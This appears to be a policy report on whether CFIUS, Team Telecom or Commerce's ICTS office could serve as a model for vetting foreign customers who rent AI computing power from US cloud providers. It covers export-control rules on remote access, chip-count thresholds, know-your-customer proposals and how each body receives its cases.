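# CFIUS, Team Telecom and the Commerce supply-chain office as models for vetting foreign cloud customers

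## The three review bodies and the question of foreign cloud customers

American companies rent out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) to customers around the world. One open policy question is whether several federal agencies should jointly vet the foreign customers, as agencies already do for foreign investors and foreign-owned telecommunications carriers. Three existing bodies could serve as models. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, along with some smaller stakes and land deals. A committee known as Team Telecom reviews foreign participation in telecommunications. The Commerce Department's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (the ICTS office) can restrict technology linked to foreign adversaries.

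The three bodies differ most in who makes the decision. CFIUS settles the great majority of its cases itself and can refer the ones it cannot resolve to the President. Team Telecom only advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent regulator, which decides whether to follow the advice. The ICTS office works for the Secretary of Commerce, who makes the decision but must consult other agencies. Its record is therefore evidence about a different design from the two committees, one in which a single department runs the review and the others comment on it.

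### Renting computing power

A cloud provider owns data centers full of networked computers and rents out their use over the internet. A customer in Jakarta can open an account, run programs on chips in Virginia and pay by the hour. In the most basic form of the business, called infrastructure as a service, the provider supplies processors, storage and network connections, and the customer chooses the software. The provider knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, but it may know little about what the programs do.

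Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and serving a finished model to many users also takes large numbers of chips. Few organizations own that much equipment, so many developers rent it. Renting complicates the export controls that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. A company that cannot lawfully import an advanced chip may still be able to use the same chip through remote access, meaning over a network without possessing it. Rules written for shipments don't fit such rentals well because no chip crosses a border.

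Customer verification means checking who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Banks have long done this under the name "know your customer". An identity document may be enough for an individual, but for a company the provider has to find the owners behind the registered name, and sometimes the owners behind those, because a firm that expects a refusal can set up a subsidiary or shell company in a third country and rent through it.

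The federal government has already linked customer verification to the ICTS office. *Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS)*, a Biden-era web page from the Bureau of Industry and Security, listed two relevant executive orders among those the office carried out. Executive Order 13984 directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose "know your customer" requirements for infrastructure providers, mainly to address malicious hackers. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added record-keeping when a foreign person rents capacity to train certain large AI models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

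A provider can verify that a customer is a university laboratory with a state-owned parent and still not know whether renting it computing power is dangerous. Deciding whether to allow the rental may require intelligence about the parent, technical knowledge of what it could do with the chips, and some view of the diplomatic cost of refusing. No single agency has all of this, which is the basic case for a joint review.

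### Origins and powers of the three bodies

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS in May 1975 by an executive order, *Foreign Investment in the United States* (1975). A Treasury representative chaired the small group, which monitored foreign investment, reviewed deals with possible major implications for the national interest and sent recommendations to other White House bodies. It had no authority to stop a deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) traces how Congress later strengthened the process. In 1988, amid concern about Japanese purchases of defense-related firms, Congress wrote the review process into section 721 of the Defense Production Act. In 2007, after a dispute over a United Arab Emirates company's plan to buy commercial operations at six American ports, Congress established the committee itself in statute.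 A 2018 law extended the reviews beyond takeovers to some minority stakes in businesses that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to certain land deals near military sites and ports. The Treasury Secretary still chairs the committee, which has eight other full members.

According to its annual report for 2025, CFIUS clears a transaction when no national security concern remains unresolved, and it can negotiate or impose conditions to resolve those concerns. A binding set of such conditions is called a mitigation agreement. If conditions would not be enough, the committee may refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide and can suspend it, prohibit it or force a sale after it has closed. The Congressional Research Service counted 11 presidential prohibitions by August 2026, two of which the government never enforced. More often,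 the committee uses its power without involving the President. In 2025 it adopted mitigation measures for 25 notices, the long form of filing, and in seven cases the parties abandoned their deal after CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or after they refused its terms.

Team Telecom operated for more than two decades as an informal consultation practice, without a charter. Pillsbury's *Executive Order Establishes New Committee to Review Foreign Investment in Communications Companies* (2020), a law-firm alert, dates the practice to the 1990s. The FCC would ask the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense for their views on applications with foreign ownership, and a notice from the FCC (2020) gives "Team Telecom" as the informal name for those three departments. President Trump turned the practice into a formal committee in April 2020. Under the White House's *Executive Order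 13913* (2020), the Attorney General chairs the committee, the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other standing members, and eleven other named officials serve as advisers. The order rests on the President's general powers, not on a statute like section 721, so a later president could rewrite it without Congress.

The Justice Department's *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States*, a set of questions and answers about the order, lists the types of application that reach Team Telecom. They include requests for an international Section 214 authorization, which a carrier needs to provide telecommunications service to or from the United States. They also include applications for licenses to land undersea cables, and petitions to exceed the legal limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters and wireless carriers. Team Telecom can recommend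 that the FCC deny an application or grant it only on conditions. It can also recommend changing or revoking an existing license. The FCC makes its own judgment of the public interest, weighing this advice alongside foreign policy and trade policy. The process is in regular use. In December 2026, the Justice Department opened a review connected with a plan by Verizon and the British carrier BT to combine their international business networks, as Keith (2026) reported in *Justice Department Begins National Security Review of Verizon-BT Applications*.

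The ICTS office draws its main power from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed on May 15, 2019 (Federal Register, 2019). In it he declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict transactions with a foreign interest during such an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce may prohibit a transaction if two conditions hold. First, the technology or service must come from a supplier that a foreign adversary owns, controls, directs or has under its jurisdiction. Second, the transaction must pose an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security. The Secretary can also allow an otherwise prohibited transaction on conditions, and can act on a whole class of transactions at once. In June 2023, the list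 of foreign adversaries was China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) Rule and Review Process* (2023).

The Secretary of Commerce must consult other agencies but controls most of the process. Executive Order 13873 names nine officials whom the Secretary must consult. A final rule in the Federal Register (2024), in effect since February 2025, gives the relevant agencies time to comment on an early assessment but lets the Secretary proceed to an initial determination regardless of their comments. The Secretary must seek their concurrence before the final determination. The supply-chain office has been part of BIS since March 2022, in the same bureau as the officials who license chip exports.

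The same departments recur in all three arrangements, with very different weight in each.

| Agency or official | CFIUS | Team Telecom | ICTS decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Chair | Adviser | Consulted |
| Justice | Member | Chair | Consulted |
| Commerce | Member | Adviser | Decides |
| Defense | Member | Member | Consulted |
| Homeland Security | Member | Member | Consulted |
| State | Member | Adviser | Consulted |
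| US Trade Representative | Member | Adviser | Consulted |
| Energy | Member | No named role | No named role |
| Director of National Intelligence | Non-voting; supplies threat analysis | Adviser; supplies threat analysis | Consulted |
| FCC | Not a member | Receives the advice and decides | Chairman consulted |

Commerce is the most relevant agency for vetting foreign cloud customers because it runs export controls. It decides ICTS cases, is one of nine full members of CFIUS, and only advises Team Telecom. The choice of which body to copy would therefore also determine how much say Commerce has.

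### Why a foreign cloud customer fits none of them

The legal powers of all three bodies do not extend to an ordinary cloud rental. CFIUS's authority depends on a foreigner acquiring something. The U.S. Code defines an investment here as the acquisition of an equity interest, and CFIUS may review only takeovers, certain other investments, certain real estate deals, changes in an existing investor's rights and arrangements meant to evade the law. A customer who pays for computing time acquires no shares, board seat or land. The closest case in the Congressional Research Service's list of presidential prohibitions is the 2024 order against MineOne, a crypto-mining company, which concerned real estate.

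Team Telecom's reviews depend on a license. A carrier has to apply to the FCC before it can offer certain services, and the application gives the agencies a chance to ask questions and an approval they can withhold. Renting chips from a cloud provider doesn't require an FCC application. To copy this model, the government would first have to require a permit for some rentals or attach the review to an existing permit.

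The ICTS process is a better match in scope, since its rules cover cloud-computing services and reach everyday commerce. The Congressional Research Service gives an example of how it differs from CFIUS. CFIUS might prevent a foreign buyer from taking a stake in an American chip company, while Commerce could use its ICTS powers to stop an American company from buying individual chips from a supplier in an adversary's jurisdiction. But the process guards against foreign suppliers, and when a foreign company rents from an American provider, the worry is about the buyer. The process's power to act on a class of transactions may be the more useful part to borrow, since a rule for a whole category of rentals would spare the agencies from examining each contract.

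So these bodies are mainly useful as models of procedure. Congress or the President would have to grant the authority separately, and the choice of procedure can depend on how well each body's has worked.

### Four tests

The four most important tests for such a transfer are speed, consistency, mitigation and security results. Speed covers the wait from a first filing to a usable answer, including any time before the official clock starts. CFIUS has 45 days for the initial review of a full notice, and companies can build that into a merger they have planned for months. But 45 days is too long for a software developer who needs chips this week. Most foreign customers will turn out to be harmless, so a slow review would mostly delay people whom the government has no reason to stop.

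Consistency means that similar cases get similar treatment, whichever agency leads the review and whoever is in office. Outsiders have trouble checking this at CFIUS because the law requires it to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with limited exceptions. Consistency would also matter to cloud providers, which sign up customers continuously and would need to predict which ones the government is likely to refuse.

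Mitigation, the middle course between approval and refusal, works only if the agencies can write conditions that reduce the risk and then find out whether the company meets them. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and sets of conditions. For a cloud customer, the conditions might be a cap on the number of chips, a ban on particular uses, or regular reports from the provider, which someone would have to read for as long as the rental lasted.

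Security results are the hardest to establish. The number of blocked deals measures how active a committee has been, but is little help in judging what would have happened if the deals had gone through. A buyer who is barred from acquiring one American company may find the same technology elsewhere, just as a customer refused by American cloud providers may rent from a provider in another country. Some of the relevant evidence is also classified.

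Improving a review on one test can weaken it on another. Conditions tailored to each customer may control the risk more closely, but they make it harder to treat similar cases the same way. Faster reviews also leave less time to assess threats. At Team Telecom, the Director of National Intelligence has up to 30 days to write a threat assessment for each case. A cloud review that had to finish in a day would need to rely on assessments the intelligence agencies had prepared in advance, or do without them.

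## What vetting foreign cloud customers would involve

### How customers get computing power

A customer can open an account with a large cloud provider in a few minutes, usually with an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Software does most of the checking at sign-up, mainly to catch fraud. Amazon Web Services, the largest provider, has long said it has millions of customers. That figure includes customers who run small websites or payroll systems as well as AI developers, and it doesn't separate foreign customers from American ones. A provider of that size would therefore have to sort through millions of accounts, and the figure gives little indication of how many deserve closer review.

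Advanced AI chips take longer to get. Providers often set new accounts' quotas for these chips at or near zero, and the customer has to ask for more. A company that wants thousands of chips for several months usually negotiates a contract with the provider's sales staff, who learn something about its finances and plans. But fairly large rentals can go through without negotiation. By 2025 Amazon let customers reserve up to 512 Nvidia chips at a time online, for as long as six months.

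Vetting everyone at sign-up would therefore cover a huge number of people who will never rent a powerful chip. Far fewer customers ask for a large amount of capacity, and the provider already has to decide on each such request. But if vetting happens only then, a customer can split one large request among several accounts or providers, and no single provider would see the total.

### Resellers and shell companies

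The holder of a cloud account may not be its user. A reseller buys capacity in bulk from a cloud provider and sells it to its own customers, often with technical support and a bill in the local currency. Most of this business is ordinary, but the provider's records show only the reseller. If the reseller sells to another reseller, even the first one may not know who is running programs on the chips. A vetting system would have to make resellers check their own customers, and then rely on their results, or make them give the customers' names to the provider.

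Ownership arrangements can hide a customer's identity just as well. If a Chinese AI developer sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, a provider that searches the company register should find the parent. But if the developer's founder owns the Singapore company personally, or a local partner holds the shares on the founder's behalf, the register may show no parent company. The provider would then need bank records, contracts or intelligence to link the company to the developer, and it has no right to most of these.

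Chinese demand for rented chips seems to be large. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that China could be renting computing power equal to 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That would raise the country's total access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent in 2026. The estimate is rough because it rests on reported deals, and it does not include the number of customers. A few very large developers could account for most of the rented computing power.

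### Uses that change after approval

A customer can use the same chips to rank products for an online store one month and to train a language model the next. The provider can measure how heavily the chips are used, and long, heavy traffic among thousands of them suggests a training run, though it doesn't reveal what the model is for. A harmless startup can also be bought by a company that the government would have refused as a customer.

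An approval would become less reliable the longer the customer rented. The government could make approvals expire, require customers to report changes, or have the provider monitor for changes. All three would add work throughout the rental, and close monitoring would also worry customers who keep trade secrets on the provider's machines.

### Commerce's customer-identification proposal

The Commerce Department tried to address several of these problems in a rule it proposed in January 2024 to carry out Executive Order 13984 and the part of Executive Order 14110 on foreign AI training. Each American provider of infrastructure as a service would have had to run a written program for identifying its foreign customers and make sure its foreign resellers ran similar programs. The provider would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and the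 IP addresses from which the customer used the account. It would also have had to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the account. Providers would have had to ask every customer enough questions to find out which ones were foreign.

The AI provisions would have required a provider to tell Commerce within 15 days of learning of a transaction in which a foreign person could train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have identified the customer and described the training run, including the estimated number of computing operations and the expected start and finish dates. Commerce would not have had to approve the run before it began.

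Following Executive Order 13984, the proposal required the Secretary of Commerce to consult other agencies on two kinds of decision. The Secretary could exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could also order "special measures", which were bans or conditions on accounts for particular foreign persons or for customers in a particular country. Before finding that such a measure was justified, the Secretary had to consult those officials and the Secretaries of State and the Treasury.

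This division of labor is quite different from a CFIUS for the cloud, because private companies would have verified ordinary customers and the agencies would have conferred only about exemptions and about people or countries that looked dangerous. It resembles the ICTS process in that Commerce would have made the decisions and could have acted against a whole category at once, though a special measure against a country would have shut out harmless customers there.

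Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final rule. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the main basis for the reporting provisions but left Executive Order 13984 in place, so Commerce could still return to the identification requirements. No provider has had to operate under the proposal, so for now it is useful mainly as a detailed design.

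### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS took a different approach in November 2026. It had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, so a company that could not import a chip without a license could still rent one abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law-firm alert, traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

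The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. Following a recent executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. A company now needs a BIS license to export advanced AI chips, or to pass them on abroad, when it has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to give certain customers a significant volume of computing power. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes an awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

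The customers to be vetted are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the export-control list of places under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. A subsidiary in Singapore with a parent in Shanghai counts as Chinese for this purpose. A Singapore company that a Chinese founder owns personally is harder to classify, since it may have neither a Chinese headquarters nor a parent company. BIS tells data centers and chip exporters to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries, but the license requirement itself depends on where the headquarters are.

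"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law-firm alert, the limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unit. Without that provision, an operator could split a large cluster between two buildings and stay under the limit in each.

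The provision also gives operators with several sites a reason to separate the computing power that serves customers from the listed countries, and Morrison Foerster suggests they consider doing so. The limit also seems to allow a customer to rent just under it from each of several unrelated providers. It is not entirely clear whether to add together the computing power used by several customers at one site. Morrison Foerster describes the total as what a data center provides to "companies" from those countries, which suggests adding them together, while both Wiley and the introduction to the rule refer to "an entity". The difference could matter a great deal to a provider with many small Chinese customers.

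Under BIS's rules, if a data center imports chips for permitted customers and later begins providing computing power above the limit to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license at that point. This applies even to a company that had no part in the original export. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The weakness of this exemption is that a customer can switch the same hardware to another use, and the data center is better placed than BIS to notice.

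Data centers that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue, or "face future export restrictions". That is a short time to trace the owners of every large customer, prepare an application and get an answer. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

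The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider applications case by case rather than refusing them by default. Other departments also take part in reviewing export licenses. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, subject to conditions. For those chips, licensing officials will now judge each application individually, whether a Chinese company wants to buy them or rent a large number abroad.

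The November rule also requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS regards as having a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries in consultation with the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Commerce also reserved the option to impose import restrictions and other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion, so a decision about one data center's customers could lead to a trade dispute.

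BIS put this into force without first asking for comments, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Johnson reported. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still change the limit or its method of counting. The early commercial effect may be considerable. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of the chip-research firm's work, the firm has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. That count is only weeks old, and some of the delayed deals may go ahead once licenses arrive.

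### The threshold in chips

A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Nvidia's published speed for an H100 is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. (Its headline figure is twice as high, but that relies on a shortcut for data containing many zeros, which the export rules leave out.) The calculation is then:

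989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so it reaches the limit at the same point. Newer chips are faster and reach it sooner. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP per chip | Approximate number at the limit |
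|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200, per graphics processor | 2,500 | 40,000 | 300 |

Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 graphics processors. Four racks come to about 11.5 million TPP, just under the limit, and a fifth takes the total to 14.4 million. The 512-chip online reservation would stay below the limit with H100s, at about 8.1 million, but would exceed it with B200s, at about 18.4 million. Unless BIS raises the limit, the rule will cover smaller installations with each new generation of chips.

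This is a lot of equipment for a university laboratory but very little for a leading AI company. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s could perform as many operations in about 12 days as went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, Executive Order 14110's test for reporting foreign training included a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which would take about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The new limit is less than a hundredth of that, and it triggers a license requirement rather than a report.

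TPP also measures only speed, regardless of how long the customer rents the chips. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, while one that rents 700 for two years does not, although the second can do far more computing. A limit on capacity is easier to apply at the start of a contract, when nobody knows how much computing the customer will use, but it is an imperfect guide to what the customer could build.

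### Data centers inside the United States

Foreign customers who rent chips in Virginia or Texas appear to fall outside the November rule, though its scope is unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its fuller explanation refers to data centers "wherever located", which could seem to include American ones.

In both passages, the license requirement covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips. Under the general definitions in the export regulations, an export leaves the United States, a reexport moves from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place inside a foreign country. A provider that installs chips in Virginia and keeps them there does none of these things, even if the chips came from a factory in Taiwan, because bringing goods into the United States is not a reexport. "Wherever located"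 most likely means in any foreign country, including close allies.

The rule still controls hardware and its use, although AIAIAI.FYI describes it more broadly, as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export. For foreign data centers, the rule comes close to that, since beginning to serve a Chinese customer can now require a license even if no chip moves. Wiley concludes that BIS narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

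A Chinese company can rent 2,000 H100s from a data center in Malaysia only if the operator obtains a license, but it could apparently rent them from a data center in Virginia without one, unless some other restriction applied, such as sanctions or a control on military users. There is a case for treating the two differently, since chips in Virginia are harder to smuggle away and American authorities can get a court order for the provider's records. That doesn't help much if the worry is what the customer will do with the finished model. A joint review of foreign cloud customers would add the most in American data centers, where the November rule doesn't require a license for the rental itself.

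### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its November 15 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits other officials with directing and drafting it. They came from the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy among departments, and from the Treasury Department.

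This is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The announcement gave no reason for the arrangement. Commerce may have disagreed with the other two, or the White House may have wanted a rule quickly and given the drafting to people who were available.

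BIS now has to interpret and enforce a text that it attributes to others. Its officials are the listed contacts for questions and will receive the license applications. Treasury's involvement makes some sense, because it chairs CFIUS and has experience tracing foreign ownership. But Commerce, which has formal authority over export controls, seems to have had the least say over the text of the most important cloud measure so far, so formal authority is not a reliable guide to which agency shapes a rule.

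### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct source of authority. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could clearly regulate remote access to controlled items, not just shipments of them. The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate version, S. 3519, was still in committee when IAPS published its brief in mid-2026.

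The two versions differ most in which services they cover. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service. IAPS objects that a developer could avoid coverage by training the same model on a managed platform, where the provider also supplies the software tools, and recommends that the Senate include such platforms. The House definition is broader and appears to cover software as a service, in which the customer uses a finished program over the internet. That could include a chatbot, so BIS might gain power over who can use American AI models as well as who can rent chips.

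In 2026 the Secretary of Commerce informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export two of its Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic cut off access. The letter relied on controls meant for military-intelligence users, and IAPS finds it unclear whether those controls cover a person who uses a model remotely without receiving a copy. A broad statute could settle the question, but IAPS warns Congress to be careful about how much power it delegates.

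The Senate bill also limits its coverage to the governments of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, entities located or headquartered in those countries, and persons under their jurisdiction. The definition of remote access that IAPS describes does not depend on where the chips are, so BIS could presumably apply it to data centers in the United States. A company in a third country with hidden Chinese owners would still be difficult to catch, because the bill would give BIS the power to regulate the customer but not a way to find out who it is.

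Passing the bill would not create a vetting system by itself, because BIS would still have to write rules on which rentals need permission. Congress could leave the role of other agencies to the existing licensing process or spell out a new one. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then must be reintroduced.

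## How cases reach the reviewers

Agencies can review only the cloud rentals they know about, whatever authority Congress grants them. Most CFIUS cases begin when the parties to a deal file with the committee, and Team Telecom's begin when a company applies to the FCC. Commerce's ICTS office receives no filings on individual deals, so it has to decide for itself what to investigate.

### Filing with CFIUS

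Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. The parties choose between a declaration, which CFIUS has 30 days to answer, and a notice, which is much longer and starts a full review. Either one takes time and reveals a good deal about both companies. The main reason to file is what CFIUS calls a "safe harbor". Once the committee has cleared a deal, neither it nor the President will reopen the case, with a few exceptions such as false statements by the parties or a material violation of a mitigation agreement. If the parties don't file, CFIUS can open a review after the sale has closed, and the President can order the buyer to sell.

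The law requires a filing with CFIUS for some investments in American businesses that make or develop critical technologies, generally when the business would need an export license or similar permission to send its technology to the investor. The parties must also file when an investor at least 49 percent held by a foreign government takes a stake of 25 percent or more in a business that handles critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The fine for failing to file can equal the value of the deal. In 2025 CFIUS formally found two violations and was still looking into others that companies had reported themselves.

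The export-license test would be fairly easy to adapt to cloud rentals. A provider would ask whether the customer would need a license to import the chips it wants to rent.

In 2025 companies filed 207 notices and 140 declarations, 51 of them mandatory, for deals that CFIUS found to be within its authority. These 347 filings covered fewer than 347 deals, because in 37 cases the parties withdrew a notice and filed a new one within the year, and some deals came in first as a declaration and then as a notice. CFIUS cleared 92 of the declarations and asked for a full notice for 36. For another 11, it could not reach a conclusion from the short form and told the parties they could file a notice.

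The short form, called a declaration, settled about two thirds of the cases that used it, but that share depends partly on which investors use it. Investors from Japan, France and Singapore filed the most declarations. Chinese investors filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country, but only five declarations, probably because they expected CFIUS to ask for a notice anyway. If a cloud review offered a short form, the customers least likely to raise concerns would probably use it most.

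Through its Known Investor Pilot Program, launched in 2025, Treasury is also trying to collect some of the information from foreign investors before there is a deal, so that CFIUS can handle their later filings more efficiently. Advance collection may suit cloud customers even better than investors, because a company's ownership usually changes less often than its need for chips.

CFIUS has little experience with cloud companies as such. Only six of the 2025 notices and two of the declarations involved American businesses in the industry category that covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting.

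### The search for deals that nobody filed

CFIUS also looks for non-notified transactions, which are deals it may be able to review but the parties did not file. It can open a review if any member agency has reason to believe a deal falls within the committee's authority and may raise security concerns. Leads come from other agencies, public tips, classified reporting, the press, Congress, commercial databases and the companies themselves.

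In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of potential non-notified transactions and investigated 90. Treasury opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine. In two other cases, the parties filed without a formal request after the government contacted them.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the search works. Most unfiled deals may be harmless or outside the committee's authority, or the staff may have time to pursue only a few. The figures also omit any deals CFIUS never discovered. But CFIUS says the cases it finds this way are among the most complex it considers, and some other companies presumably file because they might otherwise face an inquiry.

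A similar search for foreign cloud customers would be harder. The purchase of a company usually leaves public traces, such as a press release or an entry in a merger database, while a rental of computing power may appear only in the provider's and customer's records. Intelligence and tips would turn up some of the important cases, but the agencies would miss many others without regular reports from providers.

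### Applications to the FCC

A carrier needs the FCC's permission to offer certain services, so it has a strong reason to apply. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive branch review of applications, petitions, other filings, and existing authorizations*, the FCC generally refers an application for an international Section 214 authorization or a cable landing license to the executive branch if the applicant has "reportable foreign ownership". This means any foreign owner the applicant must disclose, generally one with a stake of at least 10 percent. The same rule covers requests to transfer or modify these licenses. The FCC (2020) also kept the discretion to refer other types of application.

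The applicant must answer a set of standard questions before or when it applies. The Code of Federal Regulations lists five subjects: corporate structure and shareholders, relationships with foreign entities, finances, compliance with the law, and business operations, including the services and network equipment involved. The FCC adopted the questions in September 2021. Kelley Drye's *FCC Adopts Standard Questions to Facilitate Executive Branch Review of Applications*, a law-firm summary, notes that the FCC developed them with the agencies that review the answers. Before then, the agencies usually sent their own questions after a referral, which added to the delay.

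Applicants also certify that they will, among other things, comply with the federal law on assisting wiretaps, make communications and records available in response to lawful requests, and name a contact in the United States who is a citizen or permanent resident. A cloud customer might similarly promise not to resell the computing power or use it for a banned purpose. If the promise proved false, the government could order the provider to cut the customer off without proving that the customer had done harm.

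Once the application is complete, the FCC lists it in a public notice and gives the agencies a period to ask for more time to review it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Referral of applications, petitions, and other filings with reportable foreign ownership*, if no agency asks, the FCC assumes that they have no concerns, and it may go ahead. In a cloud review, where most cases would be harmless, this default would save the agencies from writing an approval for each one. But it would also let a dangerous customer through whenever the staff were too busy to object in time.

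If the agencies do want a review, Team Telecom tells the FCC when the official 120-day period has begun. That can be long after the company files its application. A public notice from the FCC (2026) lists an application that Telecom Italia Sparkle, an Italian carrier, filed in December 2025. In July 2026, more than seven months later, Team Telecom notified the FCC that it was reviewing the application.

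The Justice Department's review of the Verizon-BT venture shows how broad the referral rule is. Keith reported that the jointly owned company, which the two carriers announced in June 2026, would serve multinational businesses in more than 180 countries. The rule makes no exception for allies, even one as close to the United States as Britain. It selects cases by ownership, and the agencies consider how dangerous the owner is only after a case reaches them.

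The rule can also apply to deals that look entirely domestic. In August 2026 Team Telecom began examining T-Mobile's plan to take over two fiber providers through a joint venture with Oak Hill Capital, a private equity firm. T-Mobile's majority owner is the German carrier Deutsche Telekom. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Team Telecom Probes T-Mobile’s $2B Oak Hill Fiber Deal* (2026), the FCC has said it will not act on the applications until the review ends.

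The FCC used to refer every undersea cable application to Team Telecom. In mid-2026 it adopted rules that presumptively exempt an application from referral if it meets ten national security standards (FCC, 2026). The FCC expects the change to make licensing faster and more predictable, which it wants partly because AI has increased demand for cable capacity. A cloud review could likewise exempt providers or customers that accept certain safeguards in advance. But a cable is a fixed installation with a known owner, so its compliance should be easier to check than a customer's use of rented chips.

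### How the ICTS office finds its cases

Companies do not have to file individual purchases with the ICTS office. Under *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, the 2024 Federal Register rule that governs the office's reviews, the Secretary of Commerce can open a case on the Secretary's own initiative or after a referral from another agency, and can also use information that private companies volunteer. Team Telecom may pass on what it has learned. Once Commerce is interested in a transaction, it can demand documents and sworn answers from anyone.

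Several of the companies and trade groups that commented on the rule worried about tips from industry, because a firm could report a competitor to get it banned. Some wanted Commerce to ignore such tips or to require a sworn statement that they were true. Commerce chose to accept tips without a sworn statement. It relies on its own checks, on penalties for false statements, and on giving the accused company the factual basis for an initial determination and a chance to reply. The same problem could arise with cloud rentals, since a provider that lost a large foreign customer to a rival would have a motive to report that rival.

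In practice the office has chosen suppliers to review rather than individual deals. Commerce noted in 2024 that each of its reviews so far had covered everything a single company provided. In June of that year, for example, it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, so it didn't need to review individual sales.

Commerce can also write a rule for a whole class of technology. It did this for connected vehicles in January 2025, after concluding that China or Russia could use a car's internet connection to collect data or interfere with the car remotely. As issued, the rule applies to passenger cars' automated-driving software and to the hardware and software that link the cars to outside networks. From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell cars with covered software from suppliers that have a sufficient connection to China or Russia.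 The ban on the hardware generally starts with model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian ownership or control may not sell new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there.

Under this rule, carmakers and importers investigate their own supply chains and send Commerce declarations that they comply, so Commerce doesn't have to examine every car or supply contract. A company that wants to do something the rule prohibits can apply for a specific authorization, and one that is unsure whether its plans are prohibited can ask for an advisory opinion.

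A class rule probably suits cloud customers better than the other intake methods, but cloud providers differ from carmakers. A carmaker chooses its suppliers years ahead and can refuse to buy from one that won't supply documents. A cloud provider gains new customers every day and earns money from each one it accepts, so it has less reason to check them carefully unless the penalties are substantial.

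### Overlaps between the three

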